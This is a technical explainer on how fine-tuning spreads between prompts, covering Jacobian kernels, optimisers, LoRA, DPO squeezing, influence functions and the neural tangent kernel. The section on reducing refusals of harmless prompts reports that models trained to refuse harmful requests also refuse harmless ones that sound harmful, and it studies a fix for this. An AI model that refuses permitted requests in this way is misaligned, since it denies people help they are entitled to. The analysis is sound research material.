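- **Embeddings.** The lookup table acts like a matrix multiplying a vector with a single 1 in it, at the index of the token. The dot product is 1 when the tokens are the same and 0 otherwise, so updating the embeddings directly affects only prompts that share a token with the training text.
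- **Attention values.** Right after an attention module, and for a single attention head, C_q is the attention weight on position q times the head's output matrix. A pair of positions counts only if the model attends to both, so the attention weights do the job that the on/off pattern D′D does in the ReLU network.
- **Matrices that write to the residual stream.** Their output is added straight to the hidden state, so C at the same position is the identity plus corrections from later modules. If the corrections are small, these matrices mostly pass a push on without rotating it.

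The Jacobians of two similar prompts can therefore align for one matrix and oppose each other for another. Two prompts with no words in common can still have aligned Jacobians if their intermediate vectors are similar.

The factorisation is exact for networks of ordinary size. In *The Global Empirical NTK*, Hazelden, Driscoll and colleagues (2026) prove a version that covers all of a model's hidden states at once. The dot products z′·z form a core that one forward pass can compute, and a separate operator describes how a change in one hidden state affects later ones. They checked this version on Pythia language models with 70 to 410 million parameters. Because of the core, a gradient step can change the hidden states in only a few ways if the vectors that the weights multiply span only a few directions. In a recurrent network, they found that gradient descent was very slow to learn parts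 of a task that the network's current activity represented poorly.

Using one matrix in two roles adds terms to the first-order change in the output. Holtzman, Krotov and Hanin (2026), in *Hyperparameter Transfer for Dense Associative Memories*, study a two-layer network that uses W in its first layer and Wᵀ in its second. The change in its output has four terms, two of which are the activation and filtered-input terms from above. The other two are cross terms, which arise because an update computed for one use of W also alters the other use. One cross term moves the output on x′ along the training input (after an elementwise transformation), whatever the direction of the output gradient. The extra term for language models that share one matrix between embeddings and logits is also a cross term.

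*Policy-intrinsic Demonstration Curation* (Jeong, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses the factorisation to choose extra demonstrations for training robots. At the layer that reads the robot's observations, the effect of one demonstration on another factors into the similarity of their representations, the agreement between the directions of their errors, and the sizes of those errors. If two scenes look alike but require opposite actions, training on one makes the prediction on the other worse. To score similarity and agreement using only forward passes, the method replaces the backpropagated error with the error at the output.

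On the LIBERO-100 benchmark with the Octo-Small model, robots trained on the chosen demonstrations succeeded 35.3 per cent of the time, compared with 30.9 per cent for random choice and 27.2 to 30.5 per cent for three methods based on similarity. On a larger benchmark, RoboCasa365, every method succeeded between 17.6 and 19.8 per cent of the time. These success rates were measured after complete training runs, so they support the factorisation only indirectly.

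### The same outputs, different alignment

The factors z and C come from a network's internal workings, and two models with identical outputs can have different ones. A linear model shows how much this matters. Let f(x) = θ·x, where θ = Mφ for a fixed matrix M, and let training update φ. The derivative of f(x) with respect to φ is Mᵀx, so the kernel for two inputs is

x′ᵀM Mᵀx

For x = (1, 0) and x′ = (0, 1), the kernel is 0 if M is the identity and 1 if M = [1, 0; 1, 1].

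Suppose both models start with θ = (2, 3), which makes φ equal to (2, 3) in the first and (2, 1) in the second. They give the same output on every input. After one gradient step on x with a learning rate of 0.1 and an output gradient of 1, f(x) falls from 2 to 1.9 in both models, but f(x′) stays at 3 in the first and falls to 2.9 in the second. Neither the outputs before the step nor the change in f(x) could have distinguished the two models.

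So two chat models that refuse exactly the same harmful requests may still lose those refusals at different rates under the same fine-tuning. A safety evaluation before fine-tuning measures the models' outputs, not their Jacobians.

### How the optimiser changes the product

In terms of θ, the second model's step was −ηMMᵀ∇L. An optimiser could have made the same step directly by multiplying the gradient by P = MMᵀ. A matrix used in this way is called a preconditioner. Like the matrix Λ of learning rates in the earlier formula, it goes between the two Jacobians, but it need not be diagonal:

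J(x′) P J(x)ᵀ

The choice of P can matter as much as the network. *Changing the Kernel During Training Leads to Double Descent in Kernel Regression* (2023) shows that a suitable P can replace the tangent kernel with any other kernel on a given set of inputs. (This needs the output gradients on those inputs to be linearly independent, and finding P is expensive.)

*Double Preconditioning (DoPr)* (2026) treats most popular optimisers as preconditioners built from gradients, with Adam, Shampoo and Muon as different approximations to one large matrix. Adam's P is diagonal and divides each entry of the gradient by the square root of a running average of that entry's squares. The running average includes the current gradient, so P depends on x and on earlier batches. As a result, doubling g may not double the update, and the same two prompts can interact differently at different points in a run.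 AdamW also shrinks every weight slightly at each step, regardless of the example. Because of these effects and momentum, J(x′)PJ(x)ᵀ describes Adam only approximately.

Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022), in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, derive a simpler approximation for the start of training. With a small learning rate, the running averages come from nearly identical weights, and Adam's update is close to the sign of each gradient entry. For a model with one output, the dot product of gradients then becomes

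∇f(x′) · sign(∇f(x))

This kernel is not symmetric. Let ∇f(x) = (3, 1) and ∇f(x′) = (1, −2). Their dot product is 1, so a gradient-descent step on either input moves both outputs in the same direction. Under the sign rule, the kernel value for a step on x is 1 − 2 = −1, so the outputs move in opposite directions. For a step on x′ it is 3 − 1 = 2, so they move in the same direction. Changing the optimiser can therefore reverse a spillover effect with the same model and data.

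The sign rule also ignores the size of the training error, which Ren, Bae and colleagues call the "energy", so an example that the model already predicts well moves the weights as far as a badly predicted one. Adam itself ignores error size only partly. An easy example among hard ones still causes a small update, because the hard examples keep Adam's running average of squared gradients large, but a dataset that is easy throughout can cause sizeable updates if its gradients keep the same signs.

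This approximation holds only early in training. Malladi and colleagues say that Adam's dependence on the whole gradient history makes a long-term kernel difficult to construct, and cite a concurrent result that no kernel can describe Adam late in training with large batches. Muon is further from the simple form because it transforms the momentum for each weight matrix as a whole, pushing its singular values towards a common size. For gradient descent on a squared error, the kernel and the errors determine the first-order fall in training loss. For Muon, *Training-Loss Guarantees for Muon with Finite-Step Newton--Schulz Orthogonalization* needs separate bounds on the transformed momentum to guarantee that the loss falls.

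### Frozen weights and LoRA

Freezing a weight matrix removes its term from the sum. In the two-layer network, freezing A leaves only the filtered-input term, and the interaction matrix for (2, −1) drops from 2I to zero. Freezing B instead leaves only the activation term. The matrix for (3, −1) becomes 3I, so it no longer rotates the push, and the matrix for (1, −3) becomes the identity, so it no longer reverses the push. The choice of which layers to train can therefore determine whether the hidden state on a prompt moves at all, and in which direction.

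LoRA keeps W frozen and trains the correction s·BA. (A and B now stand for LoRA's two matrices, not the layers of the example.) Usually A starts out random and B starts at zero. The gradient for A is then zero at the first step, and only B moves. Its contribution to the interaction matrix is

s² (Az′·Az) C′Cᵀ

The backward factor is the same as in full fine-tuning. The forward factor compares z and z′ only after A has reduced each to r numbers. If W has 4,096 columns and r = 64, A maps 4,032 independent directions to zero, and the first update to W doesn't change W's output for any input vector in their span.

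Most vectors do not lie there, and random projections roughly preserve dot products. Malladi and colleagues use this to prove that, at a large enough rank, LoRA leaves the kernel of ordinary gradient descent nearly unchanged with high probability. They consider the theorem meaningful only when training stays close to a linear approximation of the model. The theorem also does not cover Adam.

LoRA can link two prompts through a matrix where full fine-tuning would not. If z and z′ are at right angles, full fine-tuning of W gives a dot product of exactly zero. After LoRA's random projection to r = 64 dimensions, the dot product is typically about an eighth of the product of their lengths, and its sign is random. With r = 8, it is about a third. These random links partly cancel when summed over many matrices.

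After the first step B is no longer zero, and A starts to train as well. This adds the term

s² (z′·z) C′BBᵀCᵀ

which uses the full input vectors but lets the push through only along the r directions that B has learned. Those directions come from the fine-tuning data, so from the second step onwards the alignment between two prompts that are not in the data depends partly on what the model has just been trained on.

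## From hidden states to logits, losses and behaviour

If the Jacobians of two prompts align, a training step on x will usually move the hidden state on x′. That does not settle whether the model becomes more likely to refuse x′, or whether its answer gets better or worse. Let π(x) be the vector of next-token probabilities, and G(x, y) the derivative of the loss with respect to the logits when y is the correct token. One small gradient step on x then has three effects on x′:

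- **Hidden state:** Δh(x′) ≈ −η J(x′)J(x)ᵀg(x)
- **Log-probabilities:** Δlog π(x′) ≈ −η A(x′)K(x′, x)G(x, y)
- **Loss:** ΔL(x′) ≈ −η ∇L(x′)·∇L(x)

The hidden state has d entries, the logit vector has one entry per vocabulary token, and the loss is a single number that depends on which answer to x′ counts as correct.

Hidden states, probabilities and losses don't always change together. If the hidden state changes in a way that raises every logit by the same amount, softmax cancels the change and the probabilities stay the same. If a run trains only the matrix that produces the logits, the probabilities change but the hidden states don't, unless the model reuses that matrix for its embeddings. The same change in probabilities can also lower the loss on one prompt and raise it on another, because the right answers differ.

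### The three factors

In *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, Ren and Sutherland (2024) derive the second formula by applying the chain rule to the logits and dropping second-order terms.

The factor G(x, y) is the gradient of the training example's loss with respect to its logits. For cross-entropy it equals π(x) − e_y, where e_y has a 1 at the correct token and 0 everywhere else. This is the "energy" from the hidden-state analysis with its sign reversed, and it shrinks as the prediction improves.

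K(x′, x) is the empirical tangent kernel, the product of the logit Jacobians for the two inputs. The interaction matrix for hidden states sits inside it. If U is the matrix that turns the final hidden state into logits, and the embeddings don't share it, then

K(x′, x) = (h(x′)·h(x)) I + U J(x′)J(x)ᵀ Uᵀ

with h and J taken at the final layer. The first term comes from training U, and the second carries the change in the hidden state up to the logits.

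In *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models*, Tomihari (2026) found that the final hidden states of different texts had an average cosine similarity of 0.61 in Pythia-2.8B and 0.66 in Qwen2.5-3B. When the dot product is positive, the first term favours the same token on x′ as on x, regardless of what x′ contains. Tomihari suggests this is one reason reinforcement learning makes models more confident and their outputs less varied, because it rewards tokens that the model itself sampled and so strengthens preferences the model already had.

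The last factor, A(x′) = I − 1π(x′)ᵀ, is needed because probabilities sum to one. It subtracts the average logit change, weighted by the model's current probabilities on x′, from each logit's change.

For a whole answer, the formula sums the contributions of every token. Each token's input is the prompt plus the correct answer up to that point. K therefore compares answers as well as prompts, and the formula can predict how training on one answer affects a different answer to the same question.

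### An example with three tokens

Suppose the vocabulary is "Sorry", "Sure" and "The", and training changes only U. The final hidden states on x and x′ have length one and a dot product of 0.8, so K(x′, x) is 0.8 times the identity and the cosine between the Jacobians is 0.8.

The training prompt x is a harmful request. The model gives the three tokens probabilities of (0.2, 0.7, 0.1), and the training answer is "Sorry", so G = (−0.8, 0.7, 0.1). With η = 0.1, the logits on x′ change by (0.064, −0.056, −0.008).

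Suppose the probabilities on x′ are (0.1, 0.8, 0.1). The weighted average of the logit changes is −0.039, and subtracting it gives

Δlog π(x′) ≈ (0.103, −0.017, 0.031)

Recomputing the softmax exactly gives (0.102, −0.018, 0.030). The token "The" became more likely even though its logit fell, because the logit of "Sure", which had most of the probability, fell further.

If x′ is another harmful request, the right token is "Sorry" and the loss falls by 0.103. If x′ is a harmless question that merely sounds harmful, the right token is "Sure" and the loss rises by 0.017. The step, the Jacobians and the new probabilities are identical in the two cases. Only the error on x′ differs, and it enters through

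ΔL(x′) ≈ −η G(x′, y′)ᵀK(x′, x)G(x, y)

G(x′, y′) is (−0.9, 0.8, 0.1) for the harmful request and (0.1, −0.2, 0.1) for the harmless one, so the two vectors point in nearly opposite directions. The hidden state on x′ did not change in either case.

Ren and Sutherland show the same conflict with real images. A small classifier trained on handwritten digits assigned extra probability to "9" when shown a 4. The two digits look alike, so each update on a 9 also raised the probability of "9" for pictures of a 4.

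### What happens to other answers during fine-tuning

Ren and Sutherland then fine-tuned Pythia and Qwen1.5 models (410 million to 2.8 billion parameters) on 5,000 prompts with preferred answers. For 500 of these prompts, they tracked the log-probability of 14 kinds of reply, including the preferred answer, a less preferred one, paraphrases by ChatGPT, answers to other prompts, unrelated sentences and shuffled words.

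The preferred answer became steadily more likely. The probability of paraphrases, and even of unrelated English sentences, rose slightly at first and then fell, while that of shuffled words fell from the start. Ren and Sutherland attribute the rise and fall to two opposing effects. The kernel links ordinary English sentences to one another, so learning the preferred answer makes the others slightly more likely. This effect fades as the model learns and G shrinks, while the preferred answer's growing share of the probability makes everything else less likely.

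Fine-tuning also kept raising the probability of one training prompt's preferred answer as a reply to a different prompt. Ren and Sutherland propose this as one source of hallucination after fine-tuning, since the model may answer question A with phrases or facts it learned for question B. This remains a hypothesis because they tracked the probability of answers they supplied and did not count how often the models made this mistake.

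Two texts can be similar under the kernel even when their meanings differ. For example, training on one reply written by ChatGPT strongly affected the model's predictions on other ChatGPT replies, however different their meaning.

All these explanations assume that the relative influence of one example on the others stays fairly stable during training. Ren and Sutherland computed the kernel directly for the digit classifier and found that the ranking settled after the early epochs (passes through the data). This took too much computation for the language models, so they inferred a lower bound on the kernel's size from the observed changes in log-probability. The kernel is supposed to explain those same changes, so the check on language models is weak.

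### Pushing down an unlikely answer

Supervised fine-tuning only pulls answers up. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses pairs of answers, and raises the probability of the preferred one relative to the rejected one. The formula then has two terms with opposite signs:

Δlog π(x′) ≈ −η A(x′)[K(x′, x⁺)G⁺ − K(x′, x⁻)G⁻]

Here x⁺ is the prompt with the preferred answer and x⁻ is the prompt with the rejected one. Both G⁺ and G⁻ contain a factor that shrinks as the model learns to separate the two answers.

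In Ren and Sutherland's DPO runs, the gap between the preferred and rejected answers kept growing, but both answers eventually became less likely, as did the other replies the researchers tracked. To find where the lost probability went, they took the model's most probable token at each position of the preferred answer. The log-probability of this sequence rose from −113 to −63 within eight epochs, faster than the preferred answer had risen under supervised fine-tuning (from −130 to −90).

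"Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning" calls this the "squeezing effect", and it follows from the form of G. Lowering token y's probability changes the logits by a positive multiple of π − e_y. Every other logit therefore rises in proportion to its token's current probability, and the most likely of these tokens gains most. The table shows one large step on three tokens, with the multiple set to 1.

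| Token | Before | After pushing down C | After pushing down A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.884 | 0.732 |
| B | 0.19 | 0.114 | 0.257 |
| C | 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.011 |

Pushing down C lowers its probability by less than 0.01, but B's probability also falls by 0.076, and A gains the total lost by B and C. Pushing down A instead raises the probabilities of both B and C.

For a softmax classifier with fixed features, Ren and Sutherland proved that a gradient step against one token always lowers that token's probability and raises that of the most likely other token. The remaining tokens tend to lose probability when the distribution has a sharp peak and the penalized token was already unlikely, which is common when a human or another model wrote the rejected answers. Answers sampled from the model itself start out more likely, which may be part of why DPO works better with them.

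The proof covers only a negative push without a positive one. When the preferred and rejected answers share the same context, π cancels in G⁺ − G⁻ and only the two competing tokens get a push. The answers always share a context at the first token of a reply, so squeezing can begin only after they diverge. This matters for refusals, which often depend on the opening words.

As a remedy, Ren and Sutherland also trained Qwen1.5-1.8B on both the chosen and the rejected answers before running DPO, so that the rejected ones were no longer unlikely. With ChatGPT as judge, this model's replies beat the baseline's 47 per cent of the time before DPO and 69 per cent after four epochs. With Claude as judge, the figures were 47 and 60 per cent. The squeezing was also weaker, as the explanation predicts, although the model had twice as much supervised data.

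*Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) attributes squeezing in vision-language models to rejected answers that are too easy. For these answers, DPO's shrinking factor often does not shrink enough. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) attributes squeezing to directions in which the loss curves sharply, and proposes an optimiser that penalises this curvature.

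### Reducing refusals of harmless prompts

In practice, training a model to refuse harmful requests can also make it refuse harmless ones that sound harmful. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* fine-tuned three models on 20,000 ordinary instructions and 1,000 harmful requests paired with refusals. Refusals of both kinds of prompt rose together. The kernel between the two groups, measured at the first token of the reply, was large throughout fine-tuning.

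The proposed fix is an extra stage before safety training. It pushes the middle-layer hidden states of the two groups apart, using 250 harmless-but-alarming prompts and 500 harmful ones, and freezes the layers above. This made the kernel between the groups much smaller. The same safety training then gave these results, with the figure without the extra stage first:

| Model | Harmless prompts answered (OR-Bench) | Safe replies to harmful prompts | OpenBookQA accuracy | Preferred over the standard model's replies |
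|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 72% → 83% | 72% → 81% | 41% → 38% | 51.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34% → 71% | 95% → 94% | 47% → 44% | 45.8% |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 59% → 85% | 93% → 91% | 45% → 39% | 46.0% |

The models answered many more prompts with little loss of safety, but all three lost some accuracy on OpenBookQA, a test of science questions, and the two larger ones gave slightly worse replies. Adding alarming but harmless prompts from the same source to the ordinary training data helped much less, with Qwen2.5-7B reaching 53 per cent on OR-Bench.

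This is encouraging evidence for the kernel account, but not a clean test of it. The study measured the kernel by its Frobenius norm, which does not depend on the sign of the effect. The extra stage also changed the hidden states, which could make the two kinds of prompt easier to tell apart regardless of how the kernel changed.

### Stiffness and forgetting

The third formula, for the loss, depends only on the dot product of two loss gradients. *Stiffness* (Fort, Nowak and colleagues, 2019) calls two inputs stiff if a small step on one also lowers the loss on the other, and anti-stiff if the step raises that loss. It measures stiffness by the sign of the dot product or by the cosine between the gradients. In the three-token example, the cosine between the loss gradients is 0.80 when x′ is harmful and −0.64 when it is harmless, while the cosine between the Jacobians is 0.80 in both cases.

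In image classifiers, stiffness within a class was high from early in training, and stiffness between classes grew as training continued. A network trained on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 was also stiffer between classes from the same broader category, although its training labels didn't include those categories. When the networks began to overfit, stiffness fell towards zero even within a class. Shorter gradients from smaller errors cannot alone explain this fall, because neither the sign nor the cosine depends on the gradients' lengths.

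Under plain gradient descent, the dot product of the two loss gradients is symmetric, so if a small step on x raises the loss on x′, an equally small step on x′ raises the loss on x. Ren calls such pairs contradictory.

Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Preserves Prior Knowledge Better*, use the symmetry to explain forgetting. They taught Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a model that reads images and text, to solve jigsaw puzzles, then tested whether it could still locate objects in pictures. Its score for locating objects fell from 88.8 to 6.1 after supervised training on bare answers, but only to 88.4 after reinforcement learning. Supervised training on correct solutions generated during the reinforcement learning run left the score at 84.6, and this model solved 70 per cent of the puzzles, more than either of the others.

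So the choice of training data, rather than the algorithm, explains most of the difference here. Zhang and colleagues found a much larger kernel norm between the bare answers and the older tasks. They argue that solutions the model generates itself lie in regions that pretraining had already made compatible with the model's knowledge. Forgetting was worst on tasks whose answers have a format like the puzzle's, so some of the drop in score may come from a tendency to answer in the wrong format.

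### Influence functions

Stiffness describes a single step, whereas an influence function estimates how a trained model's prediction on x′ would change if x had counted slightly more in the training loss. *Influence Is the Target-Response Jacobian Times Residuals* (Geertsema and Geertsema, 2026) derives the influence function from the fact that the gradient of the total training loss is zero at the end of training.

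With n training examples, raising the weight of x by a small ε adds (ε/n)∇L(x) to that gradient. The parameters then have to move until the total is zero again. The Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, converts a small parameter change into a change in the gradient, so HΔθ = −(ε/n)∇L(x). For a prediction q, this gives

Δq(x′) ≈ −(ε/n) ∇q(x′)·H⁻¹∇L(x)

A single gradient step on x would change q(x′) by −η ∇q(x′)·∇L(x) to first order. The inverse Hessian acts as a preconditioner. It shrinks movement in directions where the loss curves steeply, because moving that way would sharply raise the loss on the other examples, and it enlarges movement in flat directions.

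Including the inverse Hessian can reverse the predicted direction of change in q. Let ∇q(x′) = (1, −1) and ∇L(x) = (1, 0.5), with curvature 10 along the first parameter and 0.1 along the second. The plain dot product is 0.5, so one gradient step on x lowers q(x′). With the inverse Hessian, the product is 0.1 − 5 = −4.9, so giving x more weight and retraining raises q(x′).

Influence also depends on how well the model fits x. For squared error and logistic loss, Geertsema and Geertsema prove that the influence equals the residual (the target minus the prediction) times the effect of raising the target by one unit. An example that the model fits perfectly therefore has zero influence, even if changing its label would move many predictions.

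One study changed training targets, refitted small networks and compared the actual shifts with two estimates, sensitivity to targets and influence. Sensitivity to targets had an R² of 0.99 to 1.00 on three tabular datasets and 0.92 on handwritten digits. Influence had a negative R² on all four, which is worse than always guessing the average shift, because it estimates the effect of changing an example's weight, not its label. Both estimates assume that training has reached a point where the gradient is zero, but fine-tuning of language models usually stops well before that.

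### Movement along a trait direction

For refusals, the most convenient quantity is often v·Δh(x′), the movement of the hidden state along a trait direction v. Two backward passes are enough to predict it. But whether a model refuses depends on its output probabilities, and the same movement can flip one refusal but not another.

Let m be the logit of "Sorry" minus the logit of "Sure" at the start of the reply. A model that always picks the more likely of the two tokens refuses when m is positive. Suppose a training step moves the hidden state by −0.5 along the refusal direction, and this lowers m by 1. On a prompt where m was 3, the probability of "Sorry" falls from 95 to 88 per cent and the model still refuses. On a prompt where m was 0.5, it falls from 62 to 38 per cent and the model answers. If the model samples its tokens instead, it answers the first prompt 12 per cent of the time,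 up from 5 per cent before the step.

Movement outside the trait direction can also affect m. Suppose m = 2h₁ + h₂ and the trait direction is the first coordinate. A change of (−0.5, 1) in the hidden state then looks like a loss of refusal when measured along the trait direction, but m stays the same because the two contributions cancel. If the step also trains the layers above, m can change even when h does not.

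*Discern Truth from Falsehood* reports a drift of this kind in the opposite direction. During safety training of Qwen2.5-1.5B, the probability of a refusal on ordinary prompts rose to about 10 per cent in the early and middle phases, mostly without producing actual refusals. (That figure sums the probabilities of a list of stock phrases, some of which are prefixes of others, so it may count some replies twice.) A count of refusals would have missed most of this change. A measured movement along v can be used to predict how many refusals will flip only if we also know how close each prompt was to the threshold.

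## The neural tangent kernel: from one step to a whole training run

The one-step formula uses the Jacobians at the current weights, but every step changes the weights and the Jacobians. We can predict a whole run from its starting weights only if the Jacobians stay nearly constant while the outputs change enough to fit the training data.

Take a network with one output f, training inputs x₁, x₂, … with targets y₁, y₂, …, and a loss equal to half the sum of the squared errors. A small step on all the examples changes the output on x′ by

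Δf(x′) ≈ η Σ_i K(x′, x_i)(y_i − f(x_i))

where K is the empirical tangent kernel at the current weights. If K keeps its starting value, written Θ from here on, the weights drop out of the problem. The change on x′ depends only on fixed kernel values and the current errors, and applying the same equation to each training input gives the next errors. We could then simulate the entire run from a table of kernel values.

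### Infinitely wide networks

Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, proved that the kernel does stay constant in the limit of infinite width. At random starting weights, it converges to a limit that depends only on the network's depth, its activation function and the variance of the weights. Two very wide networks with different random weights therefore have almost the same kernel. The kernel then stays at this limit, the neural tangent kernel (NTK), throughout training. The proof assumes:

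- a fully connected network whose weights start as independent Gaussian numbers, with each layer's sum divided by the square root of the width of the layer below;
- a smooth activation function with a bounded second derivative, which excludes ReLU (Jacot and colleagues doubt that this condition is necessary, and used ReLU in their experiments);
- hidden layers whose widths go to infinity one after another, from the bottom up;
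- a finite dataset, a fixed training time and infinitesimally small steps;
- output gradients whose total size over the run stays bounded, which squared loss guarantees because the error only shrinks.

Width matters because the output of a wide network is a sum over many units. Each weight has to move only slightly for the sum to change by 1, and such small movements hardly affect the Jacobians.

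The limit also has an explicit formula, built up one layer at a time:

Θ_next(x′, x) = Θ(x′, x) · S(x′, x) + Q(x′, x)

Q is the average product of the units' activations on the two inputs, plus a constant for the biases. S is the average product of the activation function's slopes, which for ReLU is the fraction of units that are on for both inputs. Q and S are the activation term and the filtered-input term of the two-layer network, averaged over random weights.

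*Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models* (Lee, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) proved a version for ordinary gradient descent on squared loss, with all hidden layers of the same width n. If the learning rate is below a threshold and Θ is positive definite on the training inputs, the network's output stays within order 1/√n of the linearised model's output throughout training.

This result may not hold when depth grows along with width. In *Neural Tangent Kernel Beyond the Infinite-Width Limit*, Seleznova and Kutyniok (2022) studied fully connected ReLU networks whose depth and width grow together. They found that the kernel could stay constant during training only if the initial weights were small enough for gradients to shrink from layer to layer. With larger initial weights, the kernel varied between random initializations even before training, and this variation grew exponentially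 with the ratio of depth to width. That ratio is only 0.007 for a 28-layer model with 4,000-dimensional hidden states, but the theorem does not cover transformers.

### Where training ends

With a constant kernel, every step adds to f(x′) a weighted sum of the kernel values Θ(x′, x_i), and the weights in that sum are the same for every x′. Let c_i be the total weight that example i collects over the run, and let X stand for the whole list of training inputs. Then

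f(x′) = f₀(x′) + Θ(x′, X)c

where f₀ is the output before training. The equation also holds at the training inputs themselves, where a run that fits the data ends with f(X) = y. So Θ(X, X)c = y − f₀(X), and solving for c gives

f(x′) = f₀(x′) + Θ(x′, X)Θ(X, X)⁻¹(y − f₀(X))

Apart from the starting output f₀, this is kernel regression without regularisation, a standard method in statistics. It requires Θ(X, X) to be invertible. Jacot and colleagues proved that it is when the inputs are distinct and have unit norm, the network has at least one hidden layer, and the activation function is not a polynomial.

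Language models train on cross-entropy, which has no such end point. Lee and colleagues note that some logits keep growing as long as training continues. The equation with c still holds for cross-entropy if the kernel is constant, but c then depends on when training stops.

### Examples that shield other inputs

Suppose x₁ is the only training example, and its target is 1 above the model's current output. Let Θ(x₁, x₁) = 2 and Θ(x′, x₁) = 1. Then c = 1/2, and the output on x′ rises by 0.5.

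Now add a second example, x₂, whose target is its current output, so that training should leave it where it is. Let

Θ(X, X) = [2, 1; 1, 2] and Θ(x′, X) = (1, 1.5)

Solving for c gives (2/3, −1/3). The push on x₁ alone would also raise the output on x₂, so training has to push that output back down. This also lowers the output on x′, where the total change is 2/3 − 1.5/3 = 1/6, a third of what it was before.

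The one-step formula misses this effect. At the start x₂ has no error, so it contributes nothing to the first step, and the output on x′ begins to rise as fast as it would without x₂. Once the output on x₂ has risen too, its error starts to counteract the rise on x′. With very small steps, the output on x′ rises to 0.24 and then falls to 0.17, so stopping early can leave more spillover than finishing the run. The delay comes from the eigenvalues of Θ(X, X), which are 3 and 1. The part of the error that x₁ and x₂ share shrinks three times as fast as the difference between them.

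Holding an example fixed can also increase the movement on x′. For this Θ(X, X), the output on x′ moves by 2/3 − Θ(x′, x₂)/3. If Θ(x′, x₂) is zero, it moves by 0.67 instead of 0.5, because x₁ now needs a stronger push to reach its target and x₂ does not offset the effect of that push on x′.

The same reasoning applies if x₁ is a harmless fine-tuning prompt and x₂ is a harmful request that the model already refuses. Including x₂ in the data should protect refusals on other harmful requests whose Jacobians align well with x₂'s, but may weaken refusals on those whose Jacobians do not. Whether a mixed dataset preserves refusals would then depend on how well its refusal examples cover the kinds of harmful request that matter.

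### Lazy training

Width is not the only way to keep Jacobians constant. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, call training lazy when a model and its linearised version follow nearly the same path until training stops. For squared loss, they show that this happens when

κ = ‖y − f₀‖ · ‖second derivative of f‖ / ‖J‖²

is much smaller than 1. The first factor is how far the outputs have to move. The rest measures how much the Jacobian changes, relative to its size, for each unit of that movement.

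Multiplying a model's output by a constant α multiplies the second derivative by α and ‖J‖² by α². If the starting output is zero, κ is therefore proportional to 1/α. When α is large, the model can reach its targets with only a tiny weight change, so its Jacobian barely changes.

A model with two weights, f = α(w₂w₁ − 2), illustrates this. The weights start at w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 1, so f starts at zero, and the target is 1. We set the learning rate so that the linearised model reaches the target in one step. With α = 1, the real model's output after that step is 1.08, and the kernel rises from 5 to 6.8. With α = 100, the output is 1.0008, and the kernel (divided by α²) rises from 5 to 5.016.

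Scale also explains the effect of width. In a two-layer network with m hidden units and a factor of 1/√m in front of the sum, κ shrinks as m grows, and the network becomes lazy. With a factor of 1/m, the bound on κ doesn't shrink, and the Jacobians of very wide networks can keep changing.

Chizat and colleagues also tested whether lazy training could explain the success of image classifiers. On the CIFAR-10 dataset, accuracy dropped as they raised α. In a second test with widened networks, VGG-11 reached 89.7 per cent with ordinary training and 61.7 per cent with lazy training, while ResNet-18 reached 91.0 and 56.7 per cent. The lazy networks did slightly worse on their training images (61.0 and 55.0 per cent), so much of the gap comes from failing to fit the data rather than from poor generalisation. Chizat and colleagues attribute this to a badly conditioned linearised model, in which the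 error shrinks too slowly along eigenvectors with very small eigenvalues, whereas the end-point formula assumes that training has had time to finish.

### Hidden states in the infinite-width limit

For hidden states, the NTK limit has an awkward property: the outputs change, but the hidden states that produce them barely do. The simplest example is a linear network with n hidden units,

h_i(x) = u_i x and f(x) = (1/√n) Σ_i v_i h_i(x)

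Suppose every u_i and v_i starts at 1 or −1, with signs that make the output zero. We take one step on x = 1 with a target of 1 and η = 0.5. For comparison, we replace 1/√n with 1/n and multiply the learning rate by n.

| Output scaling | Width n | Change in output | Size of change in each hidden unit | Kernel before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/√n | 4 | 1 | 0.25 | 2 → 2.125 |
| 1/√n | 10,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 2 → 2.00005 |
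| 1/n | 4 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 → 2.5 |
| 1/n | 10,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 → 2.5 |

Every version fits the target. In the wide network with 1/√n scaling, 10,000 tiny changes in the hidden activations add up because each has the same sign as the output weight that multiplies it. They account for half the change in the output, and the change in the output weights accounts for the other half.

Yang and Hu (2020), in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, show that this holds more generally. Under the NTK scaling, each coordinate of the hidden state moves by an amount of order 1/√n, and dot products between the hidden states of different inputs, divided by n, do not change in the limit. Jacot and colleagues found the small individual movements "somewhat counterintuitive", because hidden layers are usually thought to learn good representations of the data.

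This matters for trait directions, which usually come from the difference between two average hidden states. In the linear example, the hidden states for x = 1 and x = 0.5 are 1 apart when n = 4 and 50 apart when n = 10,000. The training step moves the hidden state for x = 1 by 0.5 in both cases. That movement is 50 per cent of the gap between the hidden states at the smaller width and 1 per cent at the larger, and the share goes to zero as the width grows. A theory in which this share vanishes cannot explain how fine-tuning would move the hidden state of a harmful prompt noticeably closer to those of harmless ones.

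The infinite-width limit also removes the rotation of pushes. Applying the theorem of Jacot and colleagues to the lower part of a network gives a hidden layer an interaction matrix that is a multiple of the identity, so the hidden state on x′ would move exactly along the activation gradient from x, forwards or backwards. But this requires making the lower layers infinitely wide first. If A is a square random matrix, as between two layers of equal width, and g is a vector unrelated to A, then the cosine between AAᵀg and g is only about 0.71, however large A is. So even a very wide network can rotate a push, and the gap that Grant and colleagues measured between −g and the real change does not by itself show that a model is far from the lazy regime.

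### What feature learning adds

Yang and Hu say a network learns features when the change in its hidden states per coordinate stays about the same size as the width grows, as in the lower half of the table. They proved that, for a broad family of scalings, an infinitely wide network either learns features or follows a constant kernel, but not both. The proof covers fully connected networks with certain smooth activation functions, trained for a number of steps that doesn't grow with the width. *Tensor Programs IVb* (2023) derives both kinds of limit for adaptive optimisers such as Adam.

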